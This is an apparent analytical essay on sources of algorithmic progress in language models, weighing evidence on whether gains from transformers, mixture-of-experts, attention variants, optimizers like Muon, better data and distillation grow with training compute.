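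Scale-dependent innovations account for 88% of the progress, but a smaller share depended on the growth of training runs. By the paper's extrapolation, the transformer already provided a 77-fold gain at 2017 compute levels, and only the later rise above 77 needed more compute. The payoff argument rests on this later rise, so citing the 88% in its support overstates the case. However, Forethought argues that the paper understates scale-dependence by treating the gain from mixture-of-experts as constant.

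The revised total is about 6.5 times lower than Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000, while the original total was about 3 times lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which accepts the paper's main finding, had described the closer agreement as suspicious. Both versions of the paper omit the innovations that made long contexts practical, which should also account for some of the progress. The revised total leaves more of the 22,000 to be explained by those innovations and by better data. Agreement with a figure as uncertain as 22,000 would be weak support for either version.

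The disagreement is sharper over the transformer itself. The paper attributes to Ho and colleagues an estimate that switching to the transformer gave a 60-fold compute gain. Their 2024 text gives a median of 7.2, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7, and credits the transformer with about 20% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. They used their fitted formula to predict the losses of a transformer and a non-transformer with the same size and data, then converted the difference into compute. Their data come from models that developers had built and tuned for publication, which is an advantage over a fresh reconstruction of an LSTM. But they fitted one gain for models of very different sizes and grouped LSTMs with several other designs. If the gain does grow with compute, such an average would hide the growth, so their lower figure does not refute the experiments.

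### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest transformer in the study used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the transformer's curve by almost five orders of magnitude. If the total gain is 3,360, an LSTM would need more than 4 × 10^25 FLOP to match the 2023 model, which is over eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM in the study.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tests how much an error in the exponents would matter. The exponents of the modern transformer and the LSTM differ by 0.026. If the true difference is 25% smaller or larger, and both curves still agree with the measurements at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain ranges from 485 to about 35,900. Without that constraint, it ranges from 17 to 2.16 million. The narrower range is fairer, because curves that don't match the measured runs are already known to be wrong there, but it still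 covers a factor of 74. The share of the gain from scale-dependent innovations is much more stable, at about 85% even when the total is 485. The experiments therefore provide much firmer support for the claim that the transformer's gain grew with compute than for any estimate of how much it grew.

That conclusion depends on the curves staying straight. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fitted a curve with two exponents to each of several optimizers, and loss fell more steeply in small runs than in large ones. The small-scale exponents varied somewhat between optimizers, but the large-scale ones were nearly the same. If LSTMs and transformers also converge on similar exponents, the gap between them would stop widening at some scale beyond the experiments. Subtracting the irreducible loss, as the researchers did, removes one common cause of such bending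 but not every possible one.

Part of the widening gap between transformers and LSTMs could come from poorer tuning of the larger LSTMs. The researchers took most of their LSTM settings from a 2017 study of models with about 10 million parameters. They used a single layer because it did noticeably better than two at both ends of their range, but they did not repeat the full settings search at every size. They acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or change how it scales.

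One setting that they did check, dropout, had a large effect. LSTM developers used to apply dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, to keep the network from memorising a small dataset. Removing dropout reduced the loss of an LSTM with 3.3 million parameters from 6.5 to 5.9. By the fitted LSTM curve, achieving the same improvement through scale would take about 8 times as much compute, which is as large as the whole gap between the LSTM and the modern transformer at a loss of 5.3.

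The set-up may also have held the LSTM back because its training signal reached back over only 32 tokens, while the transformer could learn from connections across the full 128. If long-range information matters more in better models, this limit would hurt larger LSTMs more. On the other hand, both designs saw only short texts, which denied the transformer much of its supposed strength. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reproduced several standard scaling results with two-layer transformers and contexts of 100 tokens, so experiments on short texts can still be informative.

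The other feature is the vocabulary table, in which every model stores a list of numbers for each of the 50,257 possible tokens. This table holds about 94% of the parameters in the largest LSTM, compared with less than half in the largest transformer. That leaves the LSTM little more than a million parameters for the recurrent layer that reads the text. As an LSTM gets wider, the recurrent layer grows faster than the table and would eventually hold most of the parameters. The fitted exponent therefore describes LSTMs whose parameters are mostly in the table, and larger LSTMs might scale better or worse.

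*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) found that xLSTM, a 2024 redesign of the LSTM, outperforms transformers at the same training compute. xLSTM needs less compute than attention to pass information along a text, so a developer can train a larger model with the same compute. This hardly affects the historical estimate, since xLSTM did not exist in 2017. But it means that the widening gap between LSTMs and transformers is evidence about one old design and cannot be generalized to all networks that read text in order.

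The researchers ran no experiments on datasets, which are hard to compare because loss depends on the text used to measure it. Data could still affect both the total gains and how they scale. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* trained transformers on artificial text and found that the scaling exponents changed steadily as the text became simpler. The gap between LSTM and transformer could therefore be wider or narrower on text other than the web pages used here. The 88% figure is a share of the gains that the paper counted, so it would fall if better data made a large contribution that did not itself grow with scale.

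### Older evidence that architecture barely changes exponents

Before this study, most researchers believed that a better architecture lowers the loss at every scale but does not change the scaling exponent. *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness et al., 2017) found no difference between the exponents of LSTMs and recurrent highway networks, or between those of two optimizers. *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (Bansal et al., 2022) found little difference in the exponent among several machine translation architectures, including LSTM-transformer hybrids.

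These results conflict with the new ones less than they seem to. Recurrent highway networks also read text one token at a time, so the 2017 comparison included no design with attention. Both studies measured how loss falls with more data, but the exponent for training compute also depends on how much larger models help. Two designs can learn equally well from additional text and still differ in how much they gain from additional parameters. According to Chen and colleagues, Kaplan and colleagues found that transformers have a better exponent for parameters than LSTMs.

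In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (2021), Droppo and Elibol had already found a steeper exponent for transformers than for LSTMs in speech models. This makes it less likely that the difference is an artifact of one tuning procedure or text dataset, but it cannot confirm the size of the gap in language models.

Experiments by Chen and colleagues in 2026 show that changing the architecture can also alter the exponent within the transformer family. They compared standard transformers with models that gain layers partway through training, after fitting a separate recipe for each design. The growing models had a gain of 1.55 at 10^20 FLOP and 1.8 at 1.2 × 10^21, and the projected gain from the fitted curves is 2.7 at 10^25. To check the curves, the researchers trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model on 8 times the compute of the largest run used for fitting, and its loss matched their prediction.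 The study of LSTMs includes no comparable check.

The effect is much weaker than the one attributed to the transformer. Between 10^20 and 10^25 FLOP, the gain from growing the model rises by a factor of about 1.7. Over the same range of LSTM compute, the fitted exponents for the LSTM and transformer imply a rise by a factor of about 25.

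## Mixture-of-experts, attention variants and optimizers

The transformer's gain over the LSTM grew quickly with compute, but one case can't show whether such growth is common. Three later innovations are useful comparisons. Mixture-of-experts layers reduce training compute, multi-query attention reduces the memory needed to run a trained model, and optimizers such as Muon let a model learn more from each training token.

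### How a mixture-of-experts model works

Besides attention, each layer of a transformer has a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward networks contain most of the model's parameters. A dense model uses all of its parameters for every token, so doubling the parameters roughly doubles the compute per token.

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward network in most or all layers with a set of networks, called experts, and a router. When a token reaches one of these layers, the router scores every expert, and the token passes only through the few with the highest scores. The layer adds their outputs, giving more weight to experts with higher scores. Training adjusts the router along with the experts. Developers usually penalize uneven loads during training, because the router can otherwise send most tokens to a few experts.

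*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Ling-mini-beta, a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which only 0.85 billion are active for any one token. Its mixture-of-experts layers have 384 experts, of which each token uses 12, plus one shared expert that processes every token. Training compute depends on the active parameters, so N in C ≈ 6ND is 0.85 billion, and training on a trillion tokens takes about 5 × 10^21 FLOP. Memory use depends on total parameters, because any token may need any expert.

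The gain might grow with scale because each expert learns only from the tokens routed to it. In Ling-mini-beta, the average expert processes about 3% of tokens. It would train on about 100 million tokens in a 3-billion-token run, but it trains on about 31 billion in a trillion-token run. The extra parameters are of little use until the experts have trained on enough text. The training curves fit this explanation, since a dense comparison model improved faster at first and Ling-mini-beta caught up later.

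### Estimates from 2 to 40

The constant twofold gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* is an upper bound from earlier studies, including one on image models. The researchers did not measure it themselves because routing is hard to get right in very small models. Forethought objects to this figure, citing two studies that found larger gains that grow with compute.

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) give the higher estimate in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*. They trained more than 100 models, most of them with mixture-of-experts layers 64 times as large as the feed-forward networks they replaced, and varied how finely they divided the experts. Splitting each expert into 16 smaller ones, and sending each token to 16 times as many, leaves the number of active parameters unchanged but gives the router many more combinations to choose from. They estimated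 that a mixture-of-experts model with the best division, trained with 10^20 FLOP, matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute. The estimated gain is more than 40-fold above 10^25 FLOP.

The largest of these models had 3.7 billion total parameters and fewer than 100 million active ones, so 10^20 FLOP is already near the upper end of the data, and the 40-fold figure requires extrapolating the curves by another five orders of magnitude. The figure is also doubtful because the fitted curves have an irreducible loss of only 0.47, compared with about 1.7 to 2.0 in the studies of web text that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites. Losses on different texts and tokenizers are not strictly comparable, but at 5 × 10^25 FLOP the formula predicts a loss of 1.37, well below the minimum estimated in those studies.

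Tian and colleagues trained over 300 models, with compute budgets of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP. To make the comparison fair, they first worked out how the best learning rate, batch size and division of compute change with scale, separately for dense and mixture-of-experts models. The gain from mixture-of-experts over dense models grew with compute in every design they tested, and also grew as the share of active experts fell, down to 0.8%. For a design with 3.1% active, they predicted a gain of more than 7 at 10^22 FLOP. Their fitted formula implies that this gain rises by a factor of about 1.26 for every tenfold increase in compute, from roughly 4.5 at 10^20 FLOP to 14 at 10^25.

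A test of the prediction outside the range of the fit compared Ling-mini-beta with a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, both trained on the same trillion tokens. The dense model used about seven times as much compute, yet the final losses differed by only about 0.01. Ling-mini-beta averaged 45.5 on a set of benchmarks, against 44.0 for the dense model, but scored much lower on one set of difficult reasoning tasks (35.7 against 48.0). One pair of models is limited evidence, but it makes a roughly sevenfold gain in compute efficiency at this scale credible.

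At 10^20 FLOP, the two studies' estimates still differ by a factor of more than four. Tian and colleagues point out that Krajewski and colleagues used sparser models, with one expert in 64 active instead of one in 32, but by Tian and colleagues' own formula that would raise the gain only from about 4.5 to 5.5. They also note that Krajewski and colleagues used the same training settings across experiments. This more likely explains the gap, because settings that suit one kind of model can make the other perform worse. The lower estimate is therefore the better guide.

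### Matching operations, memory or data

Compute-equivalent gains leave out memory, which is a large omission for mixture-of-experts models. In one example from Krajewski and colleagues, a model with a billion active parameters, trained on about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, has more than 40 billion total parameters. By their formula, the matching dense model needs 20 times as much compute but has only about 4 billion parameters, so it needs roughly a tenth of the memory.

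Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, tested how much of the advantage over dense models remains when both kinds have the same total number of parameters. They first tuned the designs of both kinds, then trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion parameters and over 50 with about 7 billion. With total parameters and training compute equal, mixture-of-experts models outperformed dense models when between about 15% and 48% of their parameters were active, and did best at about 20%. The best 2-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model nearly matched a dense model trained on 1.8 times as much compute, so the gain in compute efficiency was more than 1 but less than 1.8 times.

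The best share of active parameters is much higher here than in the work of Tian and colleagues because this study fixes the total number of parameters, so making a model sparser leaves fewer parameters to process each token, and eventually too few. Tian and colleagues instead fix the number of active parameters, so adding experts increases capacity with almost no extra operations.

The mixture-of-experts model in this comparison also needed 4.6 times as much training text to use the same compute, because only a fifth of its parameters are active for each token. This is a disadvantage where text is scarce, so Li and colleagues also trained models repeatedly on the smaller dataset that the dense model had used. The mixture-of-experts models still reached a lower loss, but repetition hurt some abilities. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts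 model scored 15.5 with fresh text and 11.2 with repeated text. A dense model with almost twice the compute scored 13.3.

| Comparison | Gain in operations | Training text | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues, 10^20 FLOP | About 20 | Best amount for each model | Over 10 times the dense model's |
| Tian and colleagues, Ling-mini-beta | About 7 | Equal | 2.9 times the dense model's |
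| Li and colleagues, fresh text | Between 1 and 1.8 | 4.6 times the dense model's | Equal |
| Li and colleagues, repeated text | Above 1 | Equal | Equal |

Whether the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grows or shrinks with scale can depend on what the comparison holds fixed. Clark and colleagues, who trained every model on 130 billion tokens, concluded in 2022 that the advantage shrinks as models grow and that dense models would eventually perform better. Krajewski and colleagues explain that a fixed amount of text leaves larger models of both kinds increasingly undertrained, and that undertraining hurts dense models less. When the amount of text increases with model size, the advantage of mixture-of-experts grows.

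The constant factor of 2 in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* is based on a mix of these kinds of comparison. One source, the study by Li and colleagues, matched total parameters, whereas the rest of the paper counts only operations. Replacing 2 with 7 would raise the paper's estimate of total progress from a factor of 3,360 to nearly 12,000, and the share from scale-dependent innovations from 88% to about 97%. But the paper covers progress only up to 2023, and most of the finely divided designs behind the factor of 7 came later. A factor of 2 may therefore be reasonable for that period, even though it is too low for current models.

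Counting operations is the right choice for the payoff argument, which concerns training efficiency, and developers can spread the experts over many chips during training. But operation counts somewhat overstate the practical benefit, because tokens must be sent between chips to reach their experts and uneven loads leave some chips idle. If a mixture-of-experts model used its chips half as efficiently as a dense one, a sevenfold reduction in operations would cut chip time by a factor of only 3.5.

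A comparison of two models seems to confirm a large gain. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. DeepSeek-V3 did as well or better on many benchmarks with less than a tenth of the compute.

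This is suggestive at best, because the models differ in much more than the use of experts. DeepSeek used different training text, a more compact form of attention and an additional training objective of predicting more than one token ahead. After pretraining, it trained the model on output from one of its own reasoning models. Meta deliberately chose a conventional design, and Llama 3.1 405B has a reputation for wasteful training. Nobody has measured how much each difference contributed, and even if they had, a single pair of models could not show whether the gain grows with scale.

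### Multi-query attention

Multi-query attention is useful mainly at large scale, but researchers can work out why on paper. An attention layer has several heads that pick out different kinds of information from the earlier text. For each token, every head computes a key, which determines how relevant the token is to later ones, and a value, which is the information it passes on. These do not change as the model generates more text, so the software caches them instead of recomputing them for each new token.

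Consider a model with 80 layers and 64 heads per layer, in which each key and each value consists of 128 numbers of 2 bytes. For a text of 32,768 tokens, the cache takes up

2 × 80 × 64 × 128 × 2 bytes × 32,768 ≈ 86 GB

where the first 2 counts the key and the value. This is more than the 80 GB of memory on an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, and it serves only one conversation. In multi-query attention, all the heads in a layer share one set of keys and values, which divides the cache by 64 and leaves about 1.3 GB. Grouped-query attention is a compromise in which groups of heads share. With eight groups, the cache would be about 11 GB. Ling-mini-beta and the dense model that Tian and colleagues compared it with both use grouped-query attention.

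A smaller cache also speeds up generation, because the chip has to read the whole cache for every token. At 3 trillion bytes per second, reading 86 GB takes 29 milliseconds, and reading 1.3 GB takes less than half a millisecond.

In a small research model with 12 layers and 12 heads of dimension 64, the full cache for a 1,024-token text takes up only 38 MB. An experiment on such a model would give a researcher no reason to care about the cache, but the same formula gives the saving for a model of any size. Researchers can therefore discover this benefit without a large training run, although Sanderson and colleagues classify multi-query attention as compute-dependent, a label that critics dispute.

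Only training runs can measure how much quality a model loses when its attention heads share keys and values, and the drop might differ between small and large models. Multi-query attention is not meant to reduce the training compute needed to reach a given loss, so it adds little to the progress that the payoff argument tries to explain. But it matters for software-only acceleration because it lets a company run more copies of an AI researcher at once on a fixed stock of chips.

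### Optimizers and the shrinking advantage of Muon

Optimizers seem to be the opposite case, with larger gains in small experiments than in large ones. AdamW, the standard optimizer for most of the past decade, adjusts each parameter separately and takes smaller steps where recent gradients (estimates of how the loss responds to each parameter) have been large. Muon treats the parameters of a layer as a matrix and rescales each update so that a few directions don't dominate. Its developers and others have reported that it halves the compute needed for training.

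Wen and colleagues suspected that such results came from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. When they changed only the learning rate in a widely used recipe for a model with 100 million parameters, AdamW became nearly twice as fast, a gain as large as many papers attribute to a new optimizer. They then tuned AdamW and ten alternatives in models with up to 0.5 billion parameters, adjusting one setting at a time until no change helped. They extrapolated the best settings to models with 1.2 billion parameters, and a full search for AdamW at that size confirmed that the extrapolation worked well.

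The gain is the estimated number of training tokens AdamW would need to match the other optimizer's loss in a model of the same size, divided by the number the other optimizer used. It is also the ratio of compute, apart from the small amount the optimizer itself uses. Muon's gain fell from 1.4 in smaller models to 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size Muon no longer improved benchmark scores, which averaged 67.0 for Muon and 67.2 for AdamW. According to a curve fitted to 16 runs, Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

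For a model of fixed size, however, Muon's gain rose with the amount of training text. Larger training runs usually increase both model size and text, which affect the gain in opposite directions, so compute alone does not determine it. A developer who trains a small model for a very long time could get more from Muon than one who uses the same compute to train a larger model.

The decline may come from settings that were not properly adapted to model size. One such setting is weight decay, which steadily pulls parameters towards zero. According to *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, weight decay should fall in inverse proportion to the model's width. With this rule and suitable learning rates, Muon and two related optimizers kept a gain of nearly 1.4 from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong rules, the gain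 vanished quickly as models grew.

Some of the researchers behind the original benchmark have since reached a similar view. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) link the shrinking gains to the usual practice of keeping weight decay constant. Their remedy, Hyperball, fixes the overall size of each weight matrix and of each update to it. Combined with Muon, it gave a 20 to 30% speed-up over methods with weight decay in models with up to 1.2 billion parameters. The original decline in gains was real for carefully tuned models, but it does not seem to be inherent in optimizers of this type.

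Results from much larger runs also count against the prediction that Muon falls behind at 7 billion parameters. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), a report from Nvidia, compared the optimizers in mixture-of-experts models with up to 72 billion total and 8 billion active parameters, at about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. In the largest model, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW even with batches twice as large. On benchmarks, Muon scored higher than AdamW in coding (63.5 against 59.0) but lower in mathematics (80.8 against 84.0).

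Muon's clearest advantage in these runs was that it tolerated very large batches, at which AdamW became less stable and less efficient. Larger batches let more chips work on a run at once, which shortens training but does not reduce the number of operations. The researchers also transferred learning rates between optimizers by matching update sizes, instead of fully tuning each optimizer. Their results show that Muon still works at this scale, but not how much compute it saves.

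According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the Chinese models GLM-5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 were all pretrained with the Muon optimizer. This suggests that several companies found it worthwhile in large runs, though perhaps as much for its stability as for its efficiency.

Muon's advantage over AdamW also depends on what researchers measure. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) found that Muon beat AdamW in small language models given equal data but lost on training time, because its extra calculations took more than half of that time. This overhead should matter less in large runs, since the calculations happen once per batch, however many tokens the batch contains. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compared models after fine-tuning, a further stage of training on narrower data. With enough pretraining text,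 the models trained with AdamW did better, and in larger models this happened at a lower ratio of text to parameters. An advantage in pretraining loss can therefore disappear after fine-tuning.

### The shape of each gain

The gain from mixture-of-experts grows with compute when researchers measure compute in operations and train each model on enough text. The formula of Tian and colleagues puts the gain well above 1 even at 10^18 FLOP, so this is not a crossover. The growth is slow. A tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 1.26 on their estimate and about 1.15 on that of Krajewski and colleagues, compared with 2.4 for the transformer over the LSTM. If training compute rises fourfold a year, the gain from mixture-of-experts rises by only 9 to 15% a year, and only this growth would be lost if compute stopped growing. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts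 Transformers* (2026) identifies theoretical conditions under which extra experts mainly change the constants in a scaling law and not its exponents. Under those conditions, even this slow growth would be absent.

Multi-query attention's compute-equivalent gain is best treated as constant at about 1, although the memory it saves grows with model size and text length. Muon's gain shrinks as models grow under conventional settings, falling below 1 at about 7 billion parameters according to the fit by Wen and colleagues. With settings adapted to model size, the gain is roughly constant at up to 1.4, at least in models small enough for careful comparison.

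## Gains from better data and from post-training

Nearly all of these measurements of architectures and optimizers hold the training text fixed and compare pretraining loss. They therefore leave out gains from better data and from post-training, the stages after pretraining in which a model learns to reason and act as an assistant. Both have mattered a great deal recently. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

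If better data and post-training help about equally at every scale, the payoff argument applies only to older progress, and progress could continue at part of its recent rate even if training runs stopped growing.

### Data as a source of progress

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that forecasters credit algorithms with all the progress that compute does not explain, although much of it comes from better data. His main example compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's later Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training procedure but scores far higher on benchmarks. Llama 2's training data was mostly web pages with little selection, while Qwen3's also included large amounts of synthetic (model-written) mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the benchmarks. Millidge also points to how much AI companies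 spend on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, two of their suppliers, each had revenue of around $1 billion. Some of this money pays doctors and scientists to write questions with worked answers, and engineers to build copies of popular websites on which models can practise.

Millidge concedes that he has no detailed evidence. His example also does not compare models at equal compute, since Qwen3's dataset was bigger as well as better, and training a model of a given size on more text takes more compute. He proposes a cleaner test in which researchers train models with old and new recipes on old and new data, using the same compute each time. He expects data to explain most of the difference.

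In September 2026, researchers published an experiment very close to this one. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published model recipe (the architecture, optimizer and training settings) and a public text collection. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a fully open model. The collections range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger and more carefully filtered web collection. The researchers trained combinations of recipes and collections at five levels of compute between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP, and in each case looked for the best way to split the compute between model size and data. Because losses on different texts are not comparable, they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks.

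At 10^19 FLOP, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0x, and replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 recipe gave 3.7x. On a logarithmic scale, data therefore provided about two thirds of the progress. The yearly gains were 1.51x for data and 1.24x for recipes.

The two gains overlap more than the researchers suggest when they call them mostly independent. Independent gains would multiply to 44 (12.0 × 3.7), but changing both together gave a gain of 1.57 times a year, which compounds to only about 15 over six years. The researchers base their claim on a grid of all 49 combinations of recipe and data at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP, in which adding a recipe effect to a data effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. But even if the effects on scores add at one level of compute, the savings in compute may not multiply. The researchers also trained each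 combination only once.

The old and new methods had the same compute budgets, so none of this progress came from larger training runs. That is evidence against applying the payoff argument to data, but only at a very small scale. The researchers warn that their runs may be too small to show gains that grow with compute or that need long texts. They think recent model research mainly made large amounts of compute usable, for example by keeping big runs stable, which saves no compute in a small model that was already stable. They also mainly tuned the learning rate, so the figure for recipes is less certain than its error bars suggest.

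The gain from better data could grow or shrink with scale. OpenWebText is large enough for a run of 10^19 FLOP, which needs about 6 billion tokens at the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. A run of 10^22 FLOP needs about 180 billion, or 20 passes over the same pages. The advantage of a larger collection would therefore grow with compute because OpenWebText runs out. The Pile, a large collection from 22 varied sources, did worse than OpenWebText in the experiment, but the researchers expect it to overtake OpenWebText in larger runs. Careful selection, on the other hand, may help a large model less, because the model has enough capacity to learn from mediocre text without learning less from the rest.

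A common reply to Millidge is that progress in data is still progress. For forecasting, this is largely right, because better-chosen text saves compute whatever one calls it, and AI researchers could work on choosing it. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* added that the line between data and algorithms is blurred. Better algorithms produce better synthetic text, and collections of practice problems for reinforcement learning were useless until someone got that kind of training to work.

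### What the measured progress consists of

The same post, by Steve Byrnes, divides progress in language models into five kinds:

- Better learning algorithms, which comprise the transformer and perhaps another factor of 10 since 2018.
- Methods that make long contexts practical. Byrnes thinks these are very important but has no figure for them.
- Optimizations for particular hardware. These require constant work but have a ceiling, since no chip can be busy more than 100% of the time.
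- Better data, including text written by human experts and by stronger models.
- Changes that are hard to express as efficiency, such as reinforcement learning and the ability to handle images.

On this account, how much data matters depends on how one measures progress. The 22,000-fold estimate by Ho and colleagues is based on loss over fixed text collections, and Byrnes argues that better training data lowers this kind of loss only slightly. Better data should matter much more for estimates based on benchmarks.

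Byrnes illustrates this with nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs about $73, against roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold reduction. He suggests a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from optimizations and 8 from data. Only the hardware figure follows from a measured trend. He chose the others to be plausible and to bring the product to 600, so they show that his account can fit the facts but are not independent evidence for it. The later experiment with recipes and text collections is much better evidence, and it also found a larger gain from data than from model design.

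Byrnes also disputes a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that efficiency improves about fourfold a year. He suspects that some of this gain is double-counted. Suppose a company buys more chips, utilization falls from 60% to 40% because the chips have to wait for each other, and the company's engineers bring it back to 60%. The engineers have achieved a 1.5-fold improvement, but anyone who had already counted the new chips at 60% utilization would count that improvement twice by adding it separately.

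One critic replied that Byrnes relied too heavily on the few innovations tested in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, when the field has produced more than 40. The critic's best example was Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021. It matched two open model families from 2023 on a test of common sense with about a tenth of the compute, and nothing in its published design obviously explains why. Byrnes answered that Gopher had trained on about 20 times as much text from books. One therefore cannot separate the effect of good data from that of unpublished improvements in method in this example, or in most comparisons between companies' models.

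### Filtering in small and large runs

The best evidence on whether data gains depend on scale concerns filtering, which removes spam, broken pages and other text that seems useless. Mohri and colleagues took random samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and applied five standard filters, which kept between 2% and 50% of the text. They trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters, often on the same text many times, and looked for the lowest loss they could reach with each version of the data, regardless of how much compute training took.

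On the smallest sample, of 670 million tokens, the 15-million-parameter model did worse with the unfiltered text than with four of the five filtered versions, and the gap showed no sign of closing. Models with 330 million parameters or more did better with the unfiltered text after enough training. They could even benefit from additional pages whose words the researchers had shuffled. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still shows that "Paris" and "France" belong together. The researchers suggest that a large model, unlike a small one, can learn this while keeping the shuffled text separate from normal prose.

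Much of the reversal happens because text is scarce. A filtered sample is much smaller than the original, so a long run has to repeat it more often, and the model learns less from each pass. A billion-parameter model trained on an unfiltered sample of 10 billion tokens needed about ten passes to beat one trained on the 13% that the RefinedWeb filter keeps. Mohri and colleagues extended the trend to a Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion tokens and projected that unfiltered text would overtake filtered text near 10^30 FLOP. Ten passes over 10 billion tokens take a model of that size about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, so the projection extends over nine orders of magnitude. Even if it is right, filtering should still help in runs of 10^26 FLOP.

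The same reversal had already appeared in models that match images with text. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) reports that keeping a tenth of the data raised average accuracy by 7.5% in a short run, but the gain shrank and then became a loss as training continued. Here too, the model had by then seen each filtered example dozens of times, and a larger pool of data could delay the reversal considerably.

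*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives a partly contrary result. The researchers ranked web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions, kept the top tenth, and trained over 500 models to compare this method with others. It had a gain of 1.8 to 2.8 over the best existing filters from 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP, and a gain of 4.7 over no filter. They assumed an unlimited supply of text, so repetition did not put the stricter filters at a disadvantage.

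The best strictness still changed with scale. Keeping the top 3% worked best at 10^20 FLOP and keeping the top 30% at 10^23. The fitted rule is

percentage kept = 4 × 10^(-5) × C^0.25

where C is training compute in FLOP. Taken literally, this reaches 100% at about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, far below the 10^30 that Mohri and colleagues projected. The two figures are not really in conflict. The rule comes from a pool that was already fairly clean and contained a good deal of synthetic text, so "no filter" means something different there, and the researchers warn that another formula might fit better near 100%.

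The value of any one strict filter therefore tends to shrink as compute grows, but developers who adjust the filter can keep most of the benefit, at least over the range of these experiments. The gain does not grow in either case in the way the payoff argument requires. If compute stopped growing, developers would keep the progress they had made through better selection, and it would not shrink any further.

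Gains from data selection can be narrow, however. In the same study, the gain over unfiltered text was 10.4 on ARC-Easy, which consists of school science questions, but only 1.8 on WinoGrande, which tests working out what a pronoun refers to. Models trained on text chosen to match ten benchmarks did best on those ten, but did worse on 39 others than models trained on text chosen by an existing filter. Some of the progress on benchmarks is thus closer to what Millidge describes as coaching for an exam.

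Developers can also improve a selection from the same web pages only so many times. Epoch AI says software-only acceleration might proceed through better practice environments for reinforcement learning, which do not come from a fixed stock of text. It adds that gains from data might be scale-dependent too, in which case this route would also need more compute.

### Distillation

Some of the saving attributed to better data actually comes from a larger model. In distillation, developers train a small model, the student, on the output of a large one, the teacher. That output may be text or the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token. Either can be much easier to learn from than ordinary web text, because the teacher has already extracted the useful patterns.

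Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters, and its training took 3% of the compute. But DistilBERT could not have existed without BERT, and training both took 103% of BERT's compute. Published figures for training compute normally include only the compressed model, which makes this look like a more than 30-fold gain in compute efficiency. The same accounting problem arises with synthetic data generated by a larger model.

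Leaving out the compute spent on the teacher is reasonable for some purposes. Once the teacher exists, a small model takes little compute to train and run, so a company can run more AI researchers on the same chips. But leaving it out is a mistake when forecasting the best models, because distillation reduces the compute needed to match the teacher and does not by itself produce a model better than the teacher.

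A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that distillation should give a single improvement when developers first adopt it, after which small models improve only as fast as large ones. Byrnes replied that this continued improvement is enough to keep costs falling. If last year's best model could be distilled into 100 billion parameters at a given level of performance, this year's better model might need only 40 billion for the same level. He thinks this explains most of the roughly threefold yearly fall in the cost of running a model of fixed quality.

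If Byrnes is right, gains from distillation depend on scale in a way that is not visible in the student's training compute. The gains continue as long as teachers improve. To the extent that teachers improve because training runs get larger, progress in small models would also slow if the stock of chips were fixed.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Much of language models' recent progress in mathematics and programming comes from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, and the program gives correct attempts a reward of 1 and the others 0. Training then makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so the correct attempts score 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. If all 16 fail,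 every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

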